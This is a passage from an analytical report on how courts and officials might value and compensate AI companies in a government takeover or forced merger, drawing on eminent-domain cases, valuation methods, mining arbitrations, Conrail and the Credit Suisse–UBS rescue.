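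Permission to train new models could matter far more. Suppose Congress required a license for each new model, and A was worth $1.5 trillion with a license and $0.3 trillion without one. With a 60 percent chance of approval, investors would value A at $1.02 trillion. In one land case the Interagency Land Acquisition Conference cites, the court treated permits as all or nothing. The owner would get the value with the permit if approval was reasonably probable, and the value without it otherwise. A's owners would then get either $1.5 trillion or $0.3 trillion. In other cases the Conference cites, courts asked what a buyer would pay given the chances, which would give A's owners $1.02 trillion. This second approach is closer to market value, and a court would probably prefer it for a company with a share price.

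The government could refuse the license and then buy A for $0.3 trillion. In zoning cases, courts have ignored a restriction only when its main purpose was to lower the property's value or when officials adopted it specifically to make a later taking cheaper. A refusal based on a real safety concern would therefore reduce the payment, even if the same officials later took over the company. To recover the missing $1.2 trillion, A's investors would probably need internal documents or other strong evidence that officials had used safety as a pretext.

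## Valuing profits that depend on future AI

After a court settles the legal standard and the valuation date, valuers still have to calculate the company's value. In the running example, company A is worth $1.5 trillion mainly because buyers expect large future profits, which it may never earn. Valuers can use several methods for such a business, and the results can differ by more than $1 trillion.

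### What the companies earn and owe

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to an amended filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47 percent, from 144 percent the quarter before, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

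OpenAI sold less than Anthropic and lost much more. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) put its revenue for the quarter at $10 billion, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) put its operating loss, including pay in stock, at about $13.5 billion. Both companies have also committed to large purchases of computing power. *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave Anthropic's total as $900.9 billion, and *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) gave OpenAI's as about $750 billion.

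| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15 percent | −109 percent |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | $901 billion over about two decades | about $750 billion through 2030 |

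The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's total includes what customers spend through cloud companies, while OpenAI's excludes its partners' share of some similar sales.

Current earnings account for little of either company's value. If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter revenue for a year at its adjusted margin of 15 percent, it would make a profit of about $10 billion. A value of $1.5 trillion is about 150 times that.

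### Share price

For a listed company, a court would start with the share price. This method requires only an active market that the takeover has not distorted, and the price combines the views of thousands of people risking their own money.

Anthropic's share price stayed volatile after its first day of trading. It rose 11 percent on December 4 to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). That rise added roughly $165 billion to the company's fully diluted value.

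A share price also combines every future that buyers consider possible into one number. A court that wanted to pay for A's ordinary business but not its chance of extraordinary profits could not tell from the price alone how much to attribute to each.

Company B and division C have no share price, but a valuer could apply a multiple derived from A's. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The same multiple would value OpenAI at about $0.9 trillion, far below the $1.25 trillion it has sought from investors. This calculation assumes that each dollar of revenue will lead to the same future profit at both companies. An investor in both told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another", as Dina reported. Applying a multiple to C would be even harder, because much of its work may go into its parent's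 own products and never have a selling price.

### The last private funding round

A private company's headline value is usually the price of its most recently sold shares multiplied by its total number of shares. This figure is often too high because the new shares have better terms than the old ones. Investors normally receive preferred shares, which carry protections such as a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

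Suppose B's value of $1 trillion comes from such a round. B has 10 billion shares, and the new investors paid $100 each for 0.2 billion preferred shares with a right to their money back. Suppose also that B is equally likely to end up worth $1 trillion or $0.4 trillion. The new investors get $100 a share either way. An ordinary share is worth $100 if B does well but only about $39 if it does badly, so (ignoring interest) it is worth about $69 today. All the shares together are worth $0.7 trillion, so the headline value is 43 percent too high.

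In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) made this correction for 135 American private companies with reported values above $1 billion. They valued each class of share separately, using the terms in legal filings. On average, the reported values were 48 percent above their estimates of fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double. By these estimates, almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. Thirty percent of the companies had given their latest investors priority over all others, and 24 percent had let them veto a public offering at a low price.

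The right correction to OpenAI's valuation depends on the terms of its shares, and most companies in the sample were hundreds of times smaller. A court therefore could not cut the valuation by a third based on this average alone.

The age of a funding round also matters. OpenAI last completed a major round in March, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its current round, at $1.25 trillion, is still open, and two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a lower valuation. A court would therefore have to choose between a price that was nine months old and a price that too few investors had accepted.

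### Discounted cash flow

The standard method for valuing a business without a market price is discounted cash flow. The valuer forecasts how much cash the business will have left for its investors each year, then converts each amount to its value today. At a discount rate r, cash of F arriving in n years is worth F / (1 + r)^n now. The rate is higher for riskier businesses. For the years beyond the forecast, the valuer usually assumes that the cash grows at a constant rate g. The business's value at the end of the forecast is then the following year's cash divided by (r − g).

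Suppose A has no spare cash for five years, then $211 billion in the sixth year, growing by 4 percent a year after that. At a discount rate of 12 percent, A will be worth $211 billion / 0.08, or $2.64 trillion, in five years, which is worth $1.5 trillion today. At 10 percent, today's value is $2.2 trillion, and at 14 percent it is $1.1 trillion. Experts for the two sides could plausibly defend any of the three rates.

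In this example, all of A's value comes from cash that arrives more than five years from now. OpenAI's forecasts depend even more on later years. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reports that a July presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 but a total cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. On those figures, the cash flows through 2030 reduce the company's value, so the cash flows after 2030 must account for more than 100% of it.

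The forecasts also change quickly. In May OpenAI had expected the outflow to be about $305 billion. Its figure for computing costs rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, although Stan cautioned the later number may cover more kinds of spending. OpenAI then raised its expected outflow for 2026 alone from $25 billion to $45 billion. Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

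A court would probably prefer forecasts that managers made before anyone proposed a takeover, because neither side could have designed them for the lawsuit. But managers often write forecasts to attract investors, so even these may be too optimistic.

The formula is least reliable in the advanced-AI scenario. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, interest rates would probably rise too, and a valuer would have no historical record from which to estimate r or g. As g approached r, the value given by the formula would grow without limit.

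### Replacement cost

A valuer can also estimate the cost of rebuilding the business. The earlier example put A's chips and buildings at $0.1 trillion and the cost of retraining its current models at $0.05 trillion, for a total of $0.15 trillion. Officials would find this method attractive because it requires only price lists and engineering estimates.

A cost-based valuation of company A leaves out most of what a buyer would want. A competitor with the same chips would still need A's researchers and customers, and A would move further ahead while the competitor was building. The method also fails to separate success from failure, since a training run that produces a poor model can cost as much as one that produces the best model in the world.

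The cost also depends on how fast the imaginary competitor has to build. According to Rijo, Anthropic said in its filing that computing power is significantly more expensive under short commitments than comparable power under its long contracts. An exact copy of A would therefore cost more if it had to be ready next month than if the builder could wait three years.

Replacement cost is a suitable measure when the government seizes chips to use for something else. For A as a whole, it would be useful mainly as a lower limit.

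### Weighting scenarios

Discounted cash flow normally relies on one main forecast, which works badly when a company might either dominate the economy or struggle to cover its costs. Scenario weighting values the company separately in each possible future and averages the results, weighted by probability. The figures for A below are already discounted to present value.

| What happens to A | Probability | Value today if it happens | Contribution to A's value |
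| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced-AI scenario | 10% | $9 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Ordinary success as a large software company | 40% | $1.25 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Disappointment, with prices close to costs | 50% | $0.2 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Total | 100% | | $1.5 trillion |

The advanced-AI scenario supplies 60 percent of the value but has only a 10 percent chance. If a court dropped it and scaled up the other two probabilities to total 100 percent, A would be worth $0.6 trillion / 0.9, or about $0.67 trillion. The court could instead accept that A might develop advanced AI but assume that A would then earn only as much as in the ordinary-success case. Ordinary-success profits would then have a 50 percent chance, and A would be worth about $0.73 trillion.

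The answer depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. The next table shows the result for other values and keeps the other two cases in their original proportions.

| Chance of the advanced-AI scenario | Value of A | Part that comes from the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0.67 trillion | none |
| 2% | $0.83 trillion | 22% |
| 5% | $1.08 trillion | 42% |
| 10% | $1.50 trillion | 60% |
| 15% | $1.92 trillion | 70% |
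| 20% | $2.33 trillion | 77% |

Each percentage point of probability is worth about $83 billion. No expert can measure the probability of an unprecedented event to within a percentage point, and informed people's estimates for this one differ by much more.

The court also cannot work backward from A's share price. A price of $1.5 trillion fits a 10 percent chance of $9 trillion, a 5 percent chance of about $17 trillion, and a 20 percent chance of about $4.8 trillion equally well. The scenario accounts for 58 to 64 percent of the price across these three combinations, and the range would be wider if the court also doubted the values of the other two cases.

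The main advantage of scenario weighting is that each side must state its assumptions. A judge can question a witness about a 10 percent chance of $9 trillion more easily than about a 12 percent discount rate based on a similar but unstated guess.

### Option pricing

Managers can wait, learn more and drop a bad project, but a simple forecast treats their plans as fixed. Option pricing puts a value on this freedom. Valuers call it the real-options approach when they apply it to business decisions.

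Suppose A could spend $0.5 trillion on data centers for a new kind of model, with a 20 percent chance that the project will be worth $2 trillion and an 80 percent chance that it will be worth $0.1 trillion. If A has to commit now, the expected result is $0.48 trillion minus $0.5 trillion, a loss of $20 billion, so the opportunity is worth nothing to A. If A can run a cheap experiment first and build only if it succeeds, the opportunity is worth 20 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $0.3 trillion. Both figures ignore interest and the cost of the experiment.

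Valuers normally use market prices to value such options. The owner of an undeveloped copper mine has an option whose value depends on the price of copper, and decades of trading show how much that price moves. Nobody trades the success of AI research as a separate asset, so a valuer of A would have to invent the most important input.

The method also assumes that A is free to wait. A company with commitments like Anthropic's $901 billion has given up some of that freedom, because it must pay for much of the computing power even if the research fails. A's share price already includes the option's value, so adding the two would count that value twice.

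### Mines that never opened

Arbitrators have faced a similar problem when governments stopped mines before they produced anything. Their awards rest on investment treaties, so they do not bind American courts, but they show how tribunals have valued future profits.

*Tethyan v. Pakistan* concerned Reko Diq, one of the world's largest undeveloped deposits of copper and gold. Tethyan, a joint venture of the mining companies Barrick Gold and Antofagasta, explored the site, but Pakistan refused it a mining lease in 2011. The company said it had invested more than $220 million, according to Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019). In 2019 the tribunal awarded it $4.087 billion in damages, about 19 times that investment. Interest of $1.753 billion and about $62 million in costs brought the total to $5.9 billion, according to Tethyan's lawyers, Debevoise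 & Plimpton (2019).

The choice of method produced most of this difference. In Palomino and Duquesne (2020), *A new paradigm for damage claim valuation?*, traditional discounted cash flow (DCF) gave the mine a negative value. The tribunal used modern DCF instead. The traditional version allows for all of a project's risks with one high discount rate, which makes distant profits almost worthless. At 10 percent, a dollar that arrives in 40 years is worth about 2 cents today. Modern DCF first reduces uncertain amounts, such as copper revenue, to allow for their particular risks, and then discounts the result at a low rate. At 3 percent, the same dollar is worth about 31 cents, which matters greatly for a mine that might operate for more than 50 years. Brattle, a consulting firm that worked on Tethyan's valuation, calls this a real-options approach in *Valuation of copper-gold mining project*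 and considers it particularly suitable for long-lived mines.

Pakistan objected strongly to the method. *Fear of the unknown*, an article about valuation in arbitration, reports that Pakistan tried and failed in 2017 to remove one of the arbitrators, partly because he was acting as a lawyer in another case that involved the same "rare valuation method". The broader criticism is that a method has too much influence when it can raise a project's valuation from zero to $4 billion. Tethyan's owners later settled for less than the award. In 2022 Barrick agreed to return to the project, and Antofagasta left it for about $900 million, although half of the award was nearly $3 billion.

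Other arbitrators have refused to award lost profits for a mine that had not been built. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), a Canadian company claimed more than $500 million for a silver project that Peru had stopped after local protests. The tribunal found the expected profits too speculative and awarded about $18 million, roughly what the company had spent.

The tribunal in *Crystallex v. Venezuela* took a middle course. Crystallex, another Canadian company, signed a contract in 2002 to develop Las Cristinas, one of the world's 20 largest gold deposits. Venezuela denied it an environmental permit in 2008 and later ended the contract. Crystallex claimed more than $3 billion. In 2016 the tribunal awarded it $1.202 billion plus interest, according to IISD's *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2016).

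The Crystallex tribunal used two market methods instead of forecasting the mine's profits. Compass Lexecon (2016), whose experts had valued the claim for Crystallex, described both methods after the award. One took Crystallex's share price from before Venezuela's actions had damaged it and adjusted it for later changes in the prices of gold companies, which gave about $1.3 billion. The other used the market values of similar gold companies in developing countries and gave about $1.1 billion. The tribunal averaged the two results. Venezuela then argued in an American court that the valuation methods were improper, as the legal database Midpage records, but the court confirmed the award in 2017. That decision did not endorse the methods, because courts rarely reopen an arbitrator's calculations.

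*Crystallex* is a better guide than *Tethyan* to valuing an AI company. The *Crystallex* tribunal accepted the company's share price as evidence of value, and buyers had paid that price for gold that might never be mined. *Tethyan* is a weak guide because geologists had measured the ore at Reko Diq and copper has a world price, whereas no one can measure the profits from advanced AI in the same way.

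### Whether to pay for the advanced-AI scenario

A's investors would argue that fair market value means what buyers pay, and buyers do pay for the chance of this scenario. If the court excluded that chance, the government would pay $0.67 trillion for a company that sold for $1.5 trillion the day before, and would get a 10 percent chance of $9 trillion for nothing. Investors could also show that the possibility was disclosed and plausible. Rijo reported that Anthropic told buyers in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

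The government's best authority is *Olson*, the 1934 case about flooded land in Minnesota. The Supreme Court there told judges to exclude any increase in value that depends on events that are possible but not "reasonably probable". A 10 percent chance hardly meets that test. The government could add that investors are guessing both whether advanced AI will arrive and whether A will be the company that profits, and that taxpayers should not have to pay the most optimistic price for a guess.

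However, a court that read *Olson* strictly would pay only for the most likely of A's three futures, disappointment, and award $0.2 trillion, a price at which no owner would sell. *Olson* also requires courts to count profitable future uses to the extent that demand for them affects the market price while the property is in private hands. Buyers of A's shares are already paying for the chance of advanced AI, whereas no private buyer would have paid for the reservoir.

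A court would therefore probably pay A's investors the full market price, including the part that comes from the scenario. The owners of B and C are at greater risk because they have no share price to rely on. Their experts would have to include the scenario as a separate line in a calculation, and a judge could easily strike it out as speculation. If that happened, and B and C had the same mix of possible futures as A, B's owners would receive $0.44 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and C's parent $0.22 trillion instead of $0.5 trillion. They would lose about $0.83 trillion between them only because the market did not price their businesses separately. Their best reply would be to cite A's share price as proof that ordinary buyers pay for such prospects.

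The government could avoid the argument by paying for the scenario only if it happens, but A's investors might not have to accept a conditional promise instead of cash.

### Whether owners could keep the profits

A company that developed advanced AI might not be able to keep $9 trillion for its owners. Competitors might develop similar systems at the same time and force prices down. Nolan noted that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, when AI was far less capable than in this scenario. A public benefit corporation like Anthropic might also decide to give up some of the money.

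Governments would very likely act too. If a few companies earned most of the income that workers earn today, voters would demand higher taxes or price controls. Suppose the $9 trillion assumes today's taxes, and there is a 50 percent chance that Congress would take two-thirds of it. The expected value in the scenario then falls to $6 trillion, and A's total value falls from $1.5 trillion to $1.2 trillion.

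Officials should not subtract this $0.3 trillion from A's share price, because investors know that governments tax large profits and the price already reflects this. The adjustment is necessary for B and C, because a valuer working from forecasts has to assume something about future taxes. The ordinary-success figure of $0.73 trillion is in effect the extreme case of this adjustment, in which competition, taxes and regulation remove all the extra profit.

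Investors might object that the government cannot use its own future taxes to justify paying less for a company. This objection is weak for a general tax on high profits, which would have reduced the owners' income even without the takeover. It is much stronger for a demand like Senator Sanders's for half of a few companies' stock. If a court would treat that demand as a taking, the owners could have claimed compensation for it, so the threat should not reduce what they receive. Otherwise, the government could pay less for a company by first threatening to seize its stock unlawfully.

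### Harm and legal liability

AI companies warn investors about dangers far beyond ordinary business risks. Anthropic's October filing described risks on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The government could argue that the owners of a company that might cause such harm should receive less compensation.

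Shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm, because they can lose their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that A's models cause $10 trillion of damage when A is worth $1.5 trillion. The expected damage is $500 billion. Victims could recover at most about $1.5 trillion from A, so the expected cost to its owners is $75 billion. The other $425 billion would fall on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government helped them.

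A valuer should deduct the $75 billion unless the starting figure already reflects it. A's share price probably does, since buyers have read the warnings. Deducting the $425 billion is more controversial, and it fits the law badly because compensation measures what the owner lost. The government could argue that A's shares are worth so much partly because A can endanger other people without paying for it, and that the public should not have to buy this privilege. That argument has moral force. But if owners cannot charge for the extra benefit that A would bring the public, the government cannot consistently deduct harm to the public that the owners would never have had to pay for.

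Congress could change this by making AI companies carry insurance against catastrophic damage. The cost would lower their profits and market value, which would make a later takeover cheaper. As with a refused training license, the rule would need a genuine safety purpose.

Ordinary lawsuits and debts are easier to handle, but how much to deduct for them depends on what the government takes. If it buys the shares, A still owes its debts under the new owner, so the price should be what the shares are worth after allowing for those debts. If it takes only the chips and models, the debts stay with the company the investors still own, so deducting them from the payment would charge the investors twice.

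Computing commitments need particular care because A gets computing power in return for the money. A promise to pay $900 billion at market rates costs A's owners nothing overall. If rental prices then fell by 30 percent, A would overpay by about $270 billion over the life of the contracts, and a valuer should deduct the present value of that excess. If prices rose, the contracts would be an asset. Anthropic's long contracts are currently cheaper than renting at short notice, so they may be worth something to a buyer.

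Such contracts could still ruin a company that runs short of cash. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI needs far more to meet commitments of about $750 billion by 2030, and it expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027 even if its revenue triples. If investors refused to supply the rest and the government stepped in, OpenAI's shareholders might have as weak a claim as AIG's did.

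## Setting terms for a forced merger

A government that buys companies for cash needs a dollar value for each one. In a forced merger, each company's owners receive shares in the merged entity, and the size of their stake depends only on the companies' relative values.

### The exchange ratio

Each group's fraction of the merged entity is its company's value divided by the total of all three:

fraction for A = value of A / (value of A + value of B + value of C)

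In the running example, A's owners receive 50 percent, B's owners 33.3 percent and C's parent firm 16.7 percent. If all three companies were really worth half as much, these percentages would be the same, so valuers don't have to decide whether the whole industry is overpriced.

The exchange ratio is the number of new shares an owner gets for each old one. Suppose the merged entity creates 30 billion shares and half of them, 15 billion, go to A's side. A has 11 billion existing shares, and its options and notes could create 4 billion more, so the ratio is one to one. The merged entity has to set aside 4 billion of the new shares for the holders of options and notes. If it gave all 15 billion to A's existing shareholders and issued more shares for the options and notes later, those extra shares would also dilute the owners of B and C.

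An error in valuing one company moves money between the owners. For example, if C was actually worth only $0.2 trillion, the merged company is worth $2.7 trillion.

| Owners of | Stated value | Fraction received | True value | Value received | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.35 | −0.15 |
| B | 1.0 | 33.3% | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 16.7% | 0.2 | 0.45 | +0.25 |

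When valuers overstate one company's value, every other group loses a fraction of the overstatement equal to its share of the merged company. Here they overstated C's value by $0.3 trillion, so A's owners lose half of that and B's owners a third. In a cash purchase, taxpayers would have overpaid C's parent by the whole $0.3 trillion.

Valuing the companies by different methods can cause much larger errors. If a court accepted A's share price but removed the advanced-AI scenario from the forecasts for B and C, it would value B at $0.44 trillion and C at $0.22 trillion. A's owners would then receive about 69 percent of the merged entity instead of 50 percent, gaining about $0.58 trillion from the other owners. If the court removed the scenario for all three companies, and all three had the same mix of possible futures, the fractions would return to 50, 33.3 and 16.7 percent.

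Even when a single valuation method is used, the owners can disagree if their companies depend on advanced AI to different degrees. Suppose the advanced AI scenario accounts for 60 percent of the value of A and B but only 20 percent of C's. If a valuer halved that portion for each company, C's fraction of the combined value would rise from 16.7 to 20.5 percent. C's parent would therefore argue that advanced AI is unlikely, and the owners of A and B would argue the opposite.

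The formula divides profits but not control. If A had Anthropic's structure, the formula would provide no compensation for the Class T and Class F shares that control the company. A merger law would have to specify who elects the merged entity's directors, and it might have to compensate the people who lose that power.

### Who gets the gain from combining

Suppose the merger raises the companies' total value from $3 trillion to $3.5 trillion because they stop duplicating each other's training runs. If the old owners hold all the shares, they split the gain in proportion to their stakes. A's owners gain $0.25 trillion, B's about $0.17 trillion and C's parent about $0.08 trillion.

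In a voluntary merger, C's parent might get more, because it could refuse to take part. An equal split of the gain would give each group about $0.17 trillion. A forced merger removes this bargaining power.

The government could also claim the gain for itself, since the owners probably have no right to it under *Olson*, the flooded-land case. It might take 14.3 percent of the merged entity, worth $0.5 trillion if the forecast was right, and leave the owners with shares worth $3 trillion. But if the gain never appeared, the owners' shares would be worth only $2.57 trillion, and they could claim the $0.43 trillion shortfall. The government could wait for the gain before taking any shares, but it would then be hard to tell how much of a later rise in value came from the merger.

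The merger might also destroy value, for example if researchers quit. If the total fell to $2.5 trillion, the owners would together lose $0.5 trillion even if every exchange ratio was fair, because fair ratios only prevent one group of owners from gaining at another's expense.

### Appraisal rights

In the United States, some shareholders can challenge the terms of an ordinary merger through appraisal rights, which let an owner who did not vote for the merger ask a court for the fair value of their shares in cash. State law governs these rights, and the most important version is in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated.

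When Delaware courts appraise shares, they exclude any gain from the merger itself. Hewlett-Packard bought Aruba Networks, a maker of wireless equipment, for $24.67 a share in 2015. Some shareholders sought appraisal, and a trial judge valued their shares at $17.13, the average market price before news of the deal. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court raised this to $19.10, the deal price minus Aruba's estimate of the gains from combining, so these shareholders still got less than those who had accepted the deal.

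By the same rule, an objecting owner of 1 percent of A would receive $15 billion. If the merger produced the expected gain, that owner's shares in the merged entity would be worth $17.5 billion. Appraisal is therefore most useful to owners who think the exchange ratio is unfair or the merger will fail.

Delaware usually denies appraisal rights to owners of listed shares who receive only listed shares in a merger, since they can sell their shares. A's owners would probably have no appraisal rights in such a merger, but the owners of a private company such as B might. The shareholders of C's parent would have none because the parent would not be merging.

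A merger ordered by Congress would not automatically fall under these state rules, so Congress would have to write its own procedure. It would also need to plan for cash payments, since the merged entity would owe about $0.3 trillion if the owners of a fifth of A asked for appraisal. Congress could reduce the cash needed by letting the court award additional shares instead.

### Pricing a division with no shares

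A division such as Google DeepMind is harder to price because it shares chips, staff and data with its parent. Valuers would first prepare carve-out accounts, which estimate what the division would have earned and spent as an independent company. They would have to price many things the parent has never charged for.

The price C pays for chips could greatly affect its value. Google's own AI chips serve its search engine and outside customers as well as its AI research. Suppose C uses chips that cost its parent $20 billion a year to provide but would rent for $30 billion. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a ten-year contract at cost would make C worth about $61 billion more than a contract at market rent. C's parent could try to have C valued as if it would get chips at cost, then charge the merged entity market rent. The government could prevent this by setting the contract's terms before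 anyone values C.

Some engineers work for both the division and the rest of the firm. Those who move may forfeit unvested stock in the parent, and the merged entity would probably have to replace it to keep them. A valuer should deduct that cost from C's value, along with the value of any researchers likely to refuse to move.

Data is easier to share because the parent and the merged entity can each keep a copy. But the parent would lose exclusive use, and privacy law or promises to users might prevent some transfers. A license that covered only model training would be worth less to the merged entity than full ownership, but the parent would also give up less.

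The parent's loss may differ from C's value to the merged entity. Suppose the parent is worth $4 trillion with C and $3.4 trillion without it, because it would have to buy AI models elsewhere for its other products. It loses $0.6 trillion, but C is worth only $0.5 trillion to the merged entity. The exchange ratio should be based on the $0.5 trillion, since otherwise the owners of A and B would pay for harm that brought them no benefit. The parent could claim the other $0.1 trillion from the government, much as a farmer can claim for damage to the remaining land after a partial taking.

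The government could avoid some of these estimates by first making the parent separate C and list its shares, which would have a market price after a few weeks of trading. Senator Sanders's bill would similarly require AI divisions to separate within 90 days. But the market price is a poor guide if investors already know that the merger will happen and that its terms will follow market prices. If they priced A at $1.2 trillion, B at $1 trillion and C at $0.8 trillion, C's owners would receive 26.7 percent of a $3 trillion entity, a stake worth the same $0.8 trillion. Any set of prices that adds up to $3 trillion would match the payouts in this way, so the court would need prices from before the merger became likely.

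### The railroads and Conrail

By the early 1970s, eight major railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were bankrupt. The largest, Penn Central, lost about $851 million from mid-1970 through 1973, according to LexPlug's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases*, a summary of the litigation. Congress responded with *Public Law 93-236* (1974), which combined much of the railroads' track into a new company, Conrail. One of the law's stated purposes was to provide federal aid "at the lowest possible cost to the general taxpayer".

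The United States Railway Association, a government corporation, chose which lines Conrail would get. The Association's plan would take effect unless either house of Congress rejected it within 60 days, according to a White House paper held by the Ford Library (1975). In return for their lines, the railroads would receive Conrail securities, up to $500 million in federally guaranteed debt, and other benefits from the transfer. A Special Court had to order the transfer within 10 days of receiving the securities and debt, so Conrail could start running trains long before anyone had settled what the lines were worth.

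The railroads' creditors objected that Conrail's securities might be worth very little. They also objected that the law made the railroads keep running trains at a loss while officials planned the new system, and that these losses used up money that could have repaid creditors. A federal trial court declared parts of the law unconstitutional and blocked it.

In December 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It found that Congress had not withdrawn the owners' right to sue under the Tucker Act, so they could recover cash for any shortfall. The law was therefore constitutional even though nobody yet knew whether the securities would be adequate payment.

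Congress strengthened this protection in 1976 by adding certificates of value, which were federal promises to pay the difference if a railroad's lines turned out to be worth more than the securities and other benefits it had received. The law valued the lines at their net liquidation value, meaning what the owners could have raised, after costs, by closing the railroad and selling everything. If a railroad's lines had a liquidation value of $1 billion and it received Conrail securities worth $100 million, its certificates would pay $900 million plus interest.

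Conrail took over on April 1, 1976, and the railroads and the government began arguing about a hypothetical liquidation. They disagreed about which lines other railroads would have bought, how quickly regulators would have let the rest close, and how far the price of scrap steel would have fallen if thousands of miles of track had reached the market. The railroads' estimates of what a liquidation would have raised were several times the government's.

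Penn Central settled in late 1980 for about $2.1 billion, including interest, and gave up its Conrail securities and certificates. The government had also spent billions keeping Conrail running. It recovered part of this in 1987 by selling its Conrail shares to the public for more than $1.6 billion.

The transfer took place more than two years after the law passed, and Penn Central waited almost five more years for its money. Taxpayers carried most of the risk of error, because the certificates covered the owners if Conrail's shares proved worthless. A similar guarantee for A and B would cost far more. Liquidation value suited bankrupt railroads that lost money every day they operated, but a court would probably value a successful AI company as a working business.

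### Credit Suisse and UBS

Switzerland arranged a much faster merger when customers were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks. On March 16, 2023, the government issued an emergency ordinance to support the bank with more loans. On Sunday, March 19, it amended the ordinance so that UBS, a larger rival, could take over Credit Suisse without a shareholder vote at either bank. The banks announced the merger that evening.

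Credit Suisse's owners received one UBS share for every 22.48 of their own. Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich (2025), the Zurich commercial court, valued the UBS share at 17.11 Swiss francs, which made each Credit Suisse share worth about 0.76 francs and the whole bank about 3 billion. Credit Suisse shares had traded at 1.86 francs before the weekend, finews.asia reported. The total was about 94 percent below the bank's book value of 54 billion francs, according to Le News' *No compensation for Credit Suisse shareholders, Swiss court rules* (2025). Book value is assets minus debts, as recorded in the accounts, and is a poor guide to the worth of a bank whose customers are leaving.

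If UBS, the buyer, lost more than 5 billion francs on certain Credit Suisse assets, the government would cover up to 9 billion francs of further losses. Credit Suisse's shareholders had no comparable guarantee if the price was too low.

### The shareholders' lawsuits

Shareholders who sued the Swiss government have lost. In 2025 the Federal Supreme Court rejected a claim from two small investors who had bought Credit Suisse shares just before the rescue. They argued that the government had pressed the banks into the deal, but the court found that the government had only mediated and coordinated, according to CDBF, a Swiss banking-law center. Swissinfo's *Credit Suisse shareholder loses state liability claim* reported that the court also rejected a claim for 140,783 francs from a man who said the emergency measures had largely expropriated his 12,000 shares. Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss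 Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, describe the court as upholding the government's use of emergency powers.

Swiss merger law lets any shareholder ask a court for additional payment if the exchange ratio was unfair, and 39 plaintiffs have brought such claims against UBS in Zurich. Their valuations of a Credit Suisse share range from 2 to more than 9 francs, depending on the method, according to Swissinfo's *Credit Suisse shareholders fighting UBS face limited document access*.

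The main disagreement is about what would have happened without the merger. UBS argues that Credit Suisse would have collapsed and its shareholders would have lost everything. In June 2025 the Zurich court ordered two experts to estimate the bank's value as a going concern on March 19, 2023. SASV (2025), an investors' association that is suing UBS, took this as a rejection of UBS's argument for using the lower liquidation value. The order is encouraging for the shareholders, but the judges could still decide that the bank was worth very little that day, even as a going concern. The dispute was still open in August 2026, more than three years after the merger.

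One shareholder's claim in the litigation failed on procedure. He held about 5 million shares and wanted at least 11.19 francs for each, or about 56 million francs in total. The court put the amount in dispute at 44.76 billion francs, because if UBS lost, it would have had to pay every former shareholder the same extra amount per share. The shareholder had first sued in the wrong court, and his lawyer then filed a new copy of the complaint in Zurich's commercial court instead of the original. Because of this, the court dismissed the case as too late on December 1, 2025, without considering what the shares were worth.

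### The bond write-off

On the day of the merger, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to cancel about 16.5 billion francs of its AT1 bonds. Banks issue these bonds to absorb losses in a crisis, and the contracts allow cancellation under certain conditions. Bondholders are normally paid before shareholders, but the shareholders got 3 billion francs and the AT1 holders got nothing. The cancellation helped UBS because it left the combined bank with less debt and more capital to absorb later losses.

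About 3,000 bondholders challenged FINMA's order in court, and on October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked it (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court held that the conditions for canceling the bonds had not been met, because Credit Suisse still satisfied its capital requirements and the state had given it cash, not capital. It also held that the emergency ordinance violated the constitution, including its protection of property.

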